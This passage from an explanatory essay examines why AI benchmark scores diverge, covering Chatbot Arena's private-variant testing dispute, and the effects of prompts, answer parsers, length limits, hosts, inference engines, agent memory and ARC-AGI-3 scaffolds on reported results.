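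That range is only a bound, and OpenAI's stated reason is ordinary. Dropping a task is fair if the failure had nothing to do with the model, but not if the model caused it or if the tasks that break the equipment are also harder. When calling models over the internet, Epoch AI has seen failures caused by overloaded hosts and failures caused by models that repeated part of an answer until they hit the length limit. A reader should check whether a score covers fewer tasks than the full benchmark, and whether the rivals' scores leave out the same tasks.

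### Chatbot Arena and the 27 variants

The best-documented dispute over selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Two models' scores can be compared even if visitors never voted between them, as long as the models have opponents in common. Arena tests current models with visitors' own questions, which is an advantage over fixed exams.

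*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It combined public records, leaderboard histories and data that the company Cohere had received as a participant. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops competing models, so the critics have a seller's interest too. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones.

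To find unreleased models, "The Leaderboard Illusion" collected 5,800 battles from Arena between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. It attributed a model to a company when the model consistently named that company. It counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, plus 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their origins, and Meta's launch happened to fall within the study period. But Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its published reply.

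Providers could withdraw a variant, and the site published scores only for models that providers released. Singh and colleagues estimated the resulting advantage by simulation, but their paper gives two incompatible figures. Testing ten variants adds about 100 points according to a summary of the findings, while testing 20 adds about 50 according to the main text.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a live test on Chatbot Arena of how much a provider can gain by submitting several variants and publishing only the best score. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

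### Arena's reply

Arena answered that the 100-point figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread and was unrelated to real Arena scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also said that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was statistical noise, because their margins of error overlapped.

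Arena is right about the noise, but picking the best of several noisy scores still raises the published score. The copies' margins were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, σ is about 11, and the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 22 points. Arena's estimate implies a σ of about 5, since c is 2.25 for 50 variants, and the best of 27 would then gain about 10. Luck alone could thus plausibly have added 10 to 20 points to Meta's score at the time of release. That is far below 100, but it could change a model's rank, since four models fitted into a gap of 17 points.

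New votes gradually reduce a gain that came from luck. If a released model had 3,000 lucky votes from testing and then received 3,000 new ones, about half the gain would remain. New votes don't remove a real difference between variants, and Arena sees no reason they should, because it thinks that helping providers find their best model is "a good thing".

Singh and colleagues object that the variant voters like best may not be the best model. They trained three versions of a Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the versions beat the same Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, so the Arena data did not improve their performance there. Such training is more useful because prompts recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again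 word for word in January.

Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a judge model instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues had noted that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. The experiment shows that a developer could fit a model to Arena-style questions without making it more knowledgeable, but it can't show that any company did so with the data it received.

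Meta's high-ranking entry on Arena's leaderboard in April 2025 was an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the downloadable version as a separate entry. People who chose Llama 4 because of the ranking were getting a different model from the one voters had liked.

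The two sides disagreed about several other findings:

| Finding by Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few preferred providers test many variants | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any provider may submit as many as capacity allows | Use was very uneven, whether or not the rule was |
| Fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data | Open models have 40.9% if the count includes those with downloadable weights | Little: the paper lists those models separately at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6% |
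| The site silently retired 205 models and listed only 47 | It will mark retired models clearly | Arena accepted the need for a clearer record |

Retiring models can distort a Bradley–Terry ranking because a retired model's old results still affect its former opponents' scores, even as visitors' questions change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task and retired one model halfway through, which changed the final order. The simulation doesn't show that retirements distorted the real ranking. Retirement rates were also fairly close, at 80% for proprietary models and 88% to 89% for open ones.

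Arena at first responded publicly that it published only the score of the model that a provider released. Willison was disappointed, because a vendor could still submit dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and quietly withdraw the rest. The critics have the better argument here, because Arena's policy doesn't prevent this selection if the provider sees all the scores before deciding what to release.

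### What Arena has changed since

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) address some of the criticism. If a provider tested a model anonymously before release, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to do this only when a provider tested more than ten models in parallel. The new rule covers more cases but is less specific, requiring "enough" fresh votes instead of the 2,000 specified in the reply.

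Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and, since July 2025, a log of changes to its methods. A provider that wants a launch score for a model not yet available elsewhere must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the entry if the released model is different, so the rule would have covered a case like Maverick's.

Singh and colleagues had mainly asked for a fixed limit on private variants (they suggested three at a time) and permanent publication of every variant's score, but Arena adopted neither. An undated version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. Readers of the leaderboard therefore can't tell whether a new entry was a company's only candidate or the best of 27. The April rules also let a provider choose the system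 prompt for a public model, but the undated version doesn't include this permission.

### Evaluators who need the seller

An outside evaluator can also have an interest in a score if it depends on the seller for money or access to models. Arena now depends on sellers for both. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. According to its *FAQ*, Arena supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and AI labs. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, all of which develop models.

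In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). By then its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, up from $30 million in January. Labs including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch models (The Next Web, 2026), so a customer has a lot to gain from a high ranking.

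Private testing is part of what makes Arena valuable to these customers. In *LMArena*, an analysis of the company for investors, Zhang (2025) describes labs using Arena to pick the best candidates "from dozens of internal options". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit". Singh and colleagues want to restrict private testing, but Arena's customers like it, so Arena might lose business if it set a strict limit.

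None of this shows that a customer has bought a better rank. Arena's policy on unreleased models is more than a year older than the company, so revenue from evaluations can't explain how private testing began, though it may make the practice harder to give up. Some of Arena's rules limit a seller's influence. For example, once testing of a public model starts, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. Labs would also soon have no use for a leaderboard that everyone believed was for sale.

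An evaluator that depends on labs for access to their models can come under pressure even without any payment. Arena needs labs to supply unreleased models, and METR needs their permission to test them. An evaluator that publishes something unwelcome might get the next model late, or not at all. The effect of this pressure would be very hard to see in a published score. At most, readers can check whether the evaluator says who decides on publication, and whether it has ever released a result that a major customer or supplier would have wanted to hide.

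### Do sellers' own scores hold up?

Epoch AI found that independent evaluators mostly don't get lower scores on GPQA-Diamond than sellers report. This is good evidence that these biases don't grossly inflate scores on that test, since a gap should appear if sellers routinely dropped failures or published their luckiest run.

In one exception, Anthropic reported about 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but says the cause is hard to identify because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature. This gap and Cuadron's result for o1 are too few cases to show how common the problem is.

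The agreement on GPQA-Diamond also leaves a good deal untested. GPQA-Diamond is a short multiple-choice exam, so its software has few parts to adjust, and agent tasks give a seller far more room. For OpenAI's models, the check isn't fully independent either, because Epoch AI built its test on the Inspect Evals version, which includes code derived from OpenAI's. A fault in that shared code could raise both scores equally. The check also covers only the scores sellers report for their own models, so it would miss the error in the invented case where the bug only removed points, since the seller's own score was right and the rival's was too low.

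Sellers also have an honest advantage because they know how to run their models. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on the agent benchmark tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most evaluators use. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface, but Epoch AI writes on its results pages that it uses the older one for OpenAI's models. When an outsider gets a lower score than the seller, the seller may have inflated its score, or the outsider may have failed to bring out the model's full ability.

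To separate these explanations, a study would need three scores for each of many models: the developer's own, a competitor's and an independent evaluator's. If uneven debugging is common, the competitor's score should usually be the lowest. If sellers mainly inflate their own results, the developer's score should be higher than the other two, and the independent evaluator should still get a lower score when rerunning the test with the developer's exact settings. If the outsiders were running the model badly, those settings should raise the independent score to match the developer's.

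## Checking the prompt, the answer parser and the serving setup

An outsider can rerun a test with the developer's exact settings only if the developer has published them, and even a simple question-and-answer test has more settings than most reports mention. Some belong to the harness, such as the prompt, the limit on reply length and the answer parser, which is the code that finds the model's answer in its reply. Others belong to the serving setup, which includes the company that hosts the model, the software that runs it and the hardware it runs on. Settings that don't suit the model at all cause the biggest errors, most of which are easy to spot in the saved replies. It is much harder to tell whether a difference of two or three points comes from the settings or from chance.

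### Three versions of MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with four options per question. In 2023, people noticed that the MMLU scores of Meta's LLaMA models were much lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to software. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators published. Hugging Face tested the same models with both versions and with a third from HELM, Stanford University's evaluation project.

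| Model | Original code (%) | HELM (%) | EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B came third under the original code and first under EleutherAI's. Falcon 7B did no better than guessing in one version and beat LLaMA 7B in another.

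The prompts differed slightly. The original opened with a line naming the subject, HELM added the word "Question:", and EleutherAI dropped the subject line and put "Choices:" before the options. Hugging Face didn't measure how much this mattered on its own. The way each program decided what the model had answered probably mattered more:

- The original code looked up the probability the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and took the highest. A model could get the point even if it would really have written some other word.
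- HELM had the model write its most likely next piece of text and compared that with the correct letter, so any other word was wrong.
- EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each whole answer, the letter plus the text after it, and took the highest.

For the whole-answer method, the score of option k is a sum over its tokens, the fragments in which a model reads and writes text:

score(k) = Σ log P(tokenⱼ | everything before it)

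Each token has a probability below 1, so each one adds a negative number, and long answers start at a disadvantage. Take a two-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.4 and a four-token answer whose tokens each have 0.5. The totals are 0.16 and 0.0625, so the short answer wins, although the model found every token of the long one more likely. Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, describe two corrections. Dividing by the number of tokens helps, but models split text into tokens differently, so dividing by the number of characters or bytes makes for a fairer comparison. (They describe the uncorrected bias as favouring longer answers, but the arithmetic goes the other way.)

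A contributor soon changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. This made the leaderboard's scores comparable with Meta's, but scores from the earlier version are still labeled "MMLU".

In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang later reran the exam on 25 models with prompts as uniform as they could make them. All eight models available only through a company's service scored lower than the company had reported, by 3.1 points on average and by 5.0 for Claude 2.1. The 17 downloadable models scored 0.5 points higher on average than their developers had reported. Those developers also wanted high scores, so that motive can't fully explain the difference between the two groups. Access probably matters too. Anthropic's service rejected the standard prompt format for Claude 2, and Claude 3 needed an extra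 instruction because it kept answering in full sentences. Google and OpenAI had also run some of their tests on internal versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-4 that outsiders couldn't get.

A scoring method that doesn't suit the prompt format can make a score far too low. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions and got 75% to 77% with three sensible combinations of prompt and scoring method. The score fell to 21% with a fourth combination, which wrapped the question in the model's chat format and then read the letter probabilities at a position where the model might not be about to write a letter. The same mistake lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so adding a fixed number of points would not correct for it across models.

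### How much the wording matters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much accuracy changes with prompt formatting that shouldn't matter. They wrote rules for generating formats that differ only in details such as capital letters, spacing, separators and numbering. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and recorded the difference between the best and worst accuracy. The median difference was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Formatting also affected which model scored higher. If LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the order would reverse by at least two points in another.

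These results come from LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, which are now very old models. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, and later work suggests that this method caused much of the sensitivity to prompt format.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 prompt templates on seven newer models. With probability scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a school science exam, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answer and a judge model compared it with the key, the standard deviation was half a point. Human markers largely agreed with the judge.

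The improvement was smaller on GPQA-Diamond. Hua and colleagues measured how consistently the prompt templates ranked four downloadable models, where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.50, so the ranking still varied between templates, because of either their wording or chance on a small test.

The best evidence on recent reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, suggests that the prompt has little effect on their scores. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of these models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt contained only the question, another told the model to act as an expert and follow a set method, and a third required a single-letter answer. The prompt made no significant difference to any model's overall score. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 Ku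 could rule out a difference of more than two points. A model scoring 98% has little room to improve, but the weaker QwQ-32B's score was just as stable, at about 93%.

*Brittlebench* (2026), a Meta study, concludes instead that the best models are still sensitive in much the same way as small ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 2% on MMLU when the researchers added typing errors. Both studies can be right, because typing errors damage the question itself, while Ku changed only the instructions around it. Someone checking a published score normally has the same question file as the original evaluator, so Ku's experiment is closer to their situation.

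### GPQA-Diamond and the role of chance

The four libraries that Epoch AI compared handle the same 198 questions like this:

| Library | What the prompt asks for | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | Step-by-step thinking, with no set form for the answer | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line with the letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
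| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | The letter of the final answer | None | 1.0 |
| openbench, from the chip company Groq | A last line with the letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

EleutherAI's row is for models reached over the internet, and its harness has other templates for other cases.

The range that Epoch AI got for one gpt-oss model, from 74% to 80%, looks like a big effect. But if the model's true accuracy is 77%, the standard error of a single run is

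√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.030

or 3.0 points, so the two ends of the range are each one standard error from the middle. Four independent runs with that error and no real difference between them would span about 6 points on average. The range is therefore compatible with chance. It is also compatible with a real effect of a few points, which a test this small can't rule out.

The 3.0 points combine luck in which questions got into the test with luck in how the model answered them in that run. Repeating the test reduces only the second kind. Suppose a model always gets 60% of the questions right, always gets 6% wrong and has an even chance on each of the remaining 34%, for an average of 77%. Luck on the uncertain questions contributes √(0.34 × 0.25 / 198), or 2.1 points, and the selection of questions contributes about 2.2. Sixteen runs would cut the 2.1 to 0.5 and leave the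 2.2 unchanged.

Someone comparing two prompts on one model uses the same questions both times, so only run-to-run noise matters, and repeating the runs helps a lot. This also makes 3.0 points an upper limit on that noise. If Epoch AI averaged several runs for each setting, noise would explain less of its 6-point range. But Epoch AI saw similar variation between repeats with one implementation, which is more direct evidence than the formula.

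### The answer parser

Parsers produce much larger errors than prompt wording does. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's replies to the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, and rescored them with three parsers. The first took the last number in each reply and gave a score of 90.4%. The second took the number after the marker that GSM8K uses for final answers and gave 87.9%. The third looked for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign, often picked up a number from the middle of the working, and gave 54.6%.

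A parser that works with one prompt can also fail with another. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) used a parser that read only the first character of each reply. When they asked five small models to reason before answering, the replies began with words like "Let" or "First", and average accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 80% to 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A better parser brought it back to 76% on the same replies.

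*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an even more extreme case from cybersecurity testing. One model scored 0.3% when its reply had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. A score as low as 0.3% should be obvious without statistics. A parser that fails on a tenth of the replies, and more often for some models than for others, is more dangerous because it is harder to notice.

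*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a search pattern failed to extract an answer from 25.2% of the replies from Llama-3 8B, 7.4% from Llama-3 70B and 3.6% from Gemma-3 27B. A ranking of these three models would therefore partly reflect how neatly they format their answers. On ARC-Challenge, the failure rate was 0.1% or less for all three, so a parser that works on an easy test may still fail on a hard one.

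Evaluators then have to decide how to score unreadable replies. AthenaBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, left them out of the average in one of its tasks, which affected nine of the ten models in the *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* audit. When the auditors counted those replies as the worst possible answer instead, the nine models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 points. Giving zero credit is unfair to the model if the parser was at fault, but leaving the replies out rewards a model for failing to answer. Evaluators should at least report the number of unreadable replies for each model.

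Liquid AI scored its text models with an internal harness because, according to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), open-source harnesses have stricter parsers that can miss correct answers. That is a sound reason, but an outsider who repeats the test with an open-source harness may get a lower score, and Liquid AI's scores aren't comparable with rivals' scores from a stricter parser.

### The length limit

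A model that reaches the harness's limit on reply length before giving its answer gets no credit. Verma varied this limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K:

| Limit (tokens) | Replies that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

In a further run, a limit of 4,096 tokens did not improve accuracy, and the average reply grew only from 290 tokens to 293. A generous limit therefore adds very few tokens, since most replies end long before they reach it. Models that reason at length need a much higher limit. With its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used them all on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond.

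### Which company hosts the model

Anyone can run a downloadable model, and dozens of companies sell access to the popular ones. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA-Diamond, four times per host, and found that every model's scores differed between hosts. The choice of host hurt the scores of GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, more than those of the established Qwen3.

Some of the hosts' faults were simple. AtlasCloud and Mancer returned empty or incomplete replies. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised. Several hosts refused requests because of rate limits, which lowered their scores. When requests for gpt-oss went through OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock, the reasoning-effort setting didn't reach the model, so it performed the same at all three levels. These companies may have fixed the faults since, but anyone can check a log for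 errors, empty replies, replies that all stop at one length, and a reasoning setting that changes nothing.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, investigated complaints about odd benchmark scores and found that many came from users who had set the wrong temperature or a similar option. It also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents a free tool that runs six tests on a host, including a long mathematics exam because short tests miss some faults. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it has an interest in exposing bad hosts, but a host can run most of the tests itself to check whether a complaint is fair.

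Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the differences between hosts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports an experiment in which gpt-oss-120b judged the same 279 cases through two hosts, with identical prompts and no random sampling. The verdicts matched in only 217 cases. In 28 cases the verdict changed from a definite one to "conflicting", and in five it changed the other way, which is too lopsided to be noise alone. Higton, Tucker and Barrie, in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, warn about OpenRouter because it can send requests for one model to different hosts. Evaluators who use a router should fix the host and report which one they used.

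### A setting disguised as an interface

The largest score gap that a seller has blamed on other people's setups is MiniMax's 23 points. Epoch AI describes it as the difference between MiniMax's own interface and the standard one, but MiniMax (2025) explains more specifically that its M2 model reasons between tool calls and needs its earlier reasoning as input at each step. The widely used Chat Completions format, which OpenAI introduced, has no standard place for sending that reasoning back, so much of the software built on it discards the reasoning. On τ2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, M2 scored 87 when the software kept the reasoning and 64 when it didn't. The gap was 12.6 points on the web-research test BrowseComp and only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

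Changing the interface isn't strictly necessary, because MiniMax has added a reasoning field to its version of the Chat Completions format. An evaluator who passes that field back should get most or all of the benefit. MiniMax is recommending its own paid service and the figures are its own, but the explanation is plausible, and the evaluator can easily test it by checking whether earlier reasoning appears in the saved requests.

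A model can also score differently on a chatbot's website than through the programmers' interface (API). Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. Scores were 3.4 points higher through the API on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Changing the system prompt, temperature and reasoning level didn't reliably close it. The companies don't disclose exactly which model answers on the website, so part of the gap may come from a different version. Whatever the cause, a published API score is probably a little too high for a buyer whose staff will use the website.

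### The software that runs the model

Hosts and researchers run models with programs called inference engines. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested five models on five engines and a reference program, using the same weights, prompts and processor and a temperature of 0. The engine often made little difference, and Qwen3 30B's scores on GSM8K all fell within a tenth of a point. But a small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, an engine popular on personal computers.

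Two hidden defaults explained most of this gap. Ollama added an extra start marker before the prompt and penalised the model for repeating words, which is unsuitable for mathematics. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7.

Smaller differences remain even after someone corrects the defaults. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. If two possible next tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can decide between them, and the rest of the reply then differs too. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the type of processor, the number of processors and the number of requests the engine handles at once can all change a model's replies in this way.

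Pape and colleagues found that no engine was best overall, and the models kept the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The choice of engine is therefore a serious concern mainly when two models have close scores. Few readers can check this, because only 36% of the papers that released no code named their engine.

### Memory limits in agent tests

An agent test also needs a computer for the agent to work on. (The next section covers the scaffold, which can matter more than any of the settings here.) Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks an agent carries out by typing commands in a container (a sealed-off environment on a shared machine). Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing for reasons mostly unrelated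 to the model.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount and killed any container that went over it, even for a moment. The official leaderboard's system let containers go over temporarily. Anthropic therefore ran the whole benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, and kept the Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks the same.

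| | Strict limit | Three times the recommendation | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that failed because of infrastructure | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Score compared with the strict limit | – | No clear change (p = 0.40) | About 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources prevented crashes but didn't raise the score much, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than the crashes fell, because the extra memory helped agents solve tasks by letting them install large software packages or run memory-intensive tests. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science tools, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they start writing a solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The memory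 setting can therefore favour one model over another.

On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, Anthropic found that scores differed by only 1.5 points between the normal amount of memory and five times as much, across 227 problems with ten attempts each. The effect went in the same direction with its other models, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

Anthropic advises benchmark owners to specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended amount. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. This rule of thumb combines a spread of just under 2 points across moderate settings with ordinary sampling error. The gap between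 the extreme settings was 6 points, so even a 4-point lead could come from a difference in memory if nobody knows how much each agent had.

Sellers can control all this better than outsiders can. Anthropic noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because its service slows down when it is busy. A seller can avoid this problem by reserving machines for its own tests, but an outside evaluator has to share the service with other users. This adds to the legitimate advantage sellers already have from knowing how to run their models. Outsiders can reduce the sellers' advantage by running the test at different times on several days.

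### What to report, and a cheap way to vary it

A report should state at least the following, and a reader who has the logs can look for the warning signs.

| Setting | What to state | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text, system prompt, worked examples and their order | Instructions that suit one model's habits |
| Scoring | Option probabilities or written answer, and the exact parser | Many unreadable replies, or far more for one model |
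| Sampling | Temperature, reasoning level, number of runs | A reasoning level that changes nothing |
| Length | The limit and the share of replies that hit it | More than a percent or two at the limit |
| Host | Company, model version, dates, any router, treatment of failed requests | Errors and empty replies |
| Engine, if the evaluator runs the model | Name, version, numerical precision, processor | Unexplained gap from the developer's own service |
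| Agent's machine | Guaranteed and maximum memory, time limit | Containers that crash |

Even the order of worked examples can change a score substantially. Verma put the same five examples in five different orders, and Qwen3-8B's MMLU score ranged from 36% to 70%.

The cheapest experiment is to rescore the saved replies with a second parser and read every reply for which the two parsers give different results. This needs no new calls to the model and would have revealed most of the large errors described in this section.

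Varying the prompt requires new model calls, but not many. FormatSpread, a program by Sclar and colleagues, uses half of a fixed budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. It tries each format on a small batch of questions, then tries those that look extreme on more questions. Searching 320 formats on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task.

Evaluators who already repeat a test can vary the settings for almost nothing. Someone who planned to run GPQA-Diamond 16 times with one setup could instead run it once with each combination of four prompts, two temperatures and two hosts. That also makes 16 runs and 3,168 replies. Each host then has eight runs, and the standard error of the difference between the hosts' averages is at most

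3.0 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 1.5 points

so a gap of more than 3 points between the hosts is probably real. If none of the settings matters, the standard deviation of the 16 scores should be about 3 points or less, and chance would push it above 3.9 less than one time in twenty. The evaluator can publish the average of all 16 as the score and the individual results beside it. For an agent test, where each run is expensive, two memory settings are enough to start with: the benchmark's recommendation and three times that amount.

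## Checking the software that runs the agent

An agent's scaffold can change its score by far more than the six points Anthropic gained by lifting memory limits. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games. The agent sees a coloured grid and a list of legal moves, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which owns the benchmark, first had about 500 members of the public play the games. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline, which is the median among the people who completed that level. ARC Prize and OpenAI both call the software around the model a "harness", but it does the job of a scaffold.

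### OpenAI's complaint

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July 2026, officially scored 7.8%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had scored 0.4%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames much of this on two features of the official scaffold:

- After each move, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking that had led to them, so it had to work the game out again every turn.
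- Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages, so the model lost its early moves too.

OpenAI rebuilt the scaffold on its newer programming interface, the Responses API. This version kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. In one game where no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels.

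The explanation is convincing because it predicts both changes. A model that keeps its reasoning doesn't have to repeat it, so it should write less and play more consistently. MiniMax had described the same fault in other people's tests of its M2 model, and OpenAI says it had seen the fault before on another public benchmark.

The 38.3% is much weaker evidence about how Sol compares with its rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* covered it as a win over Anthropic's model, which officially scored 30.16% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). But OpenAI had improved the scaffold only for its own model. Sol also officially scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private set that ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard, which suggests that the public games are easier.

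ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older, OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the scaffold was only formally the same for every model.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two scaffolds. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model gets all the information it needs to solve a game, but only the notes it writes for itself carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, these are the two settings from OpenAI's July post. Outsiders can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

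ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the Semi-Private set for each level of reasoning effort (costs here are rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
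| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
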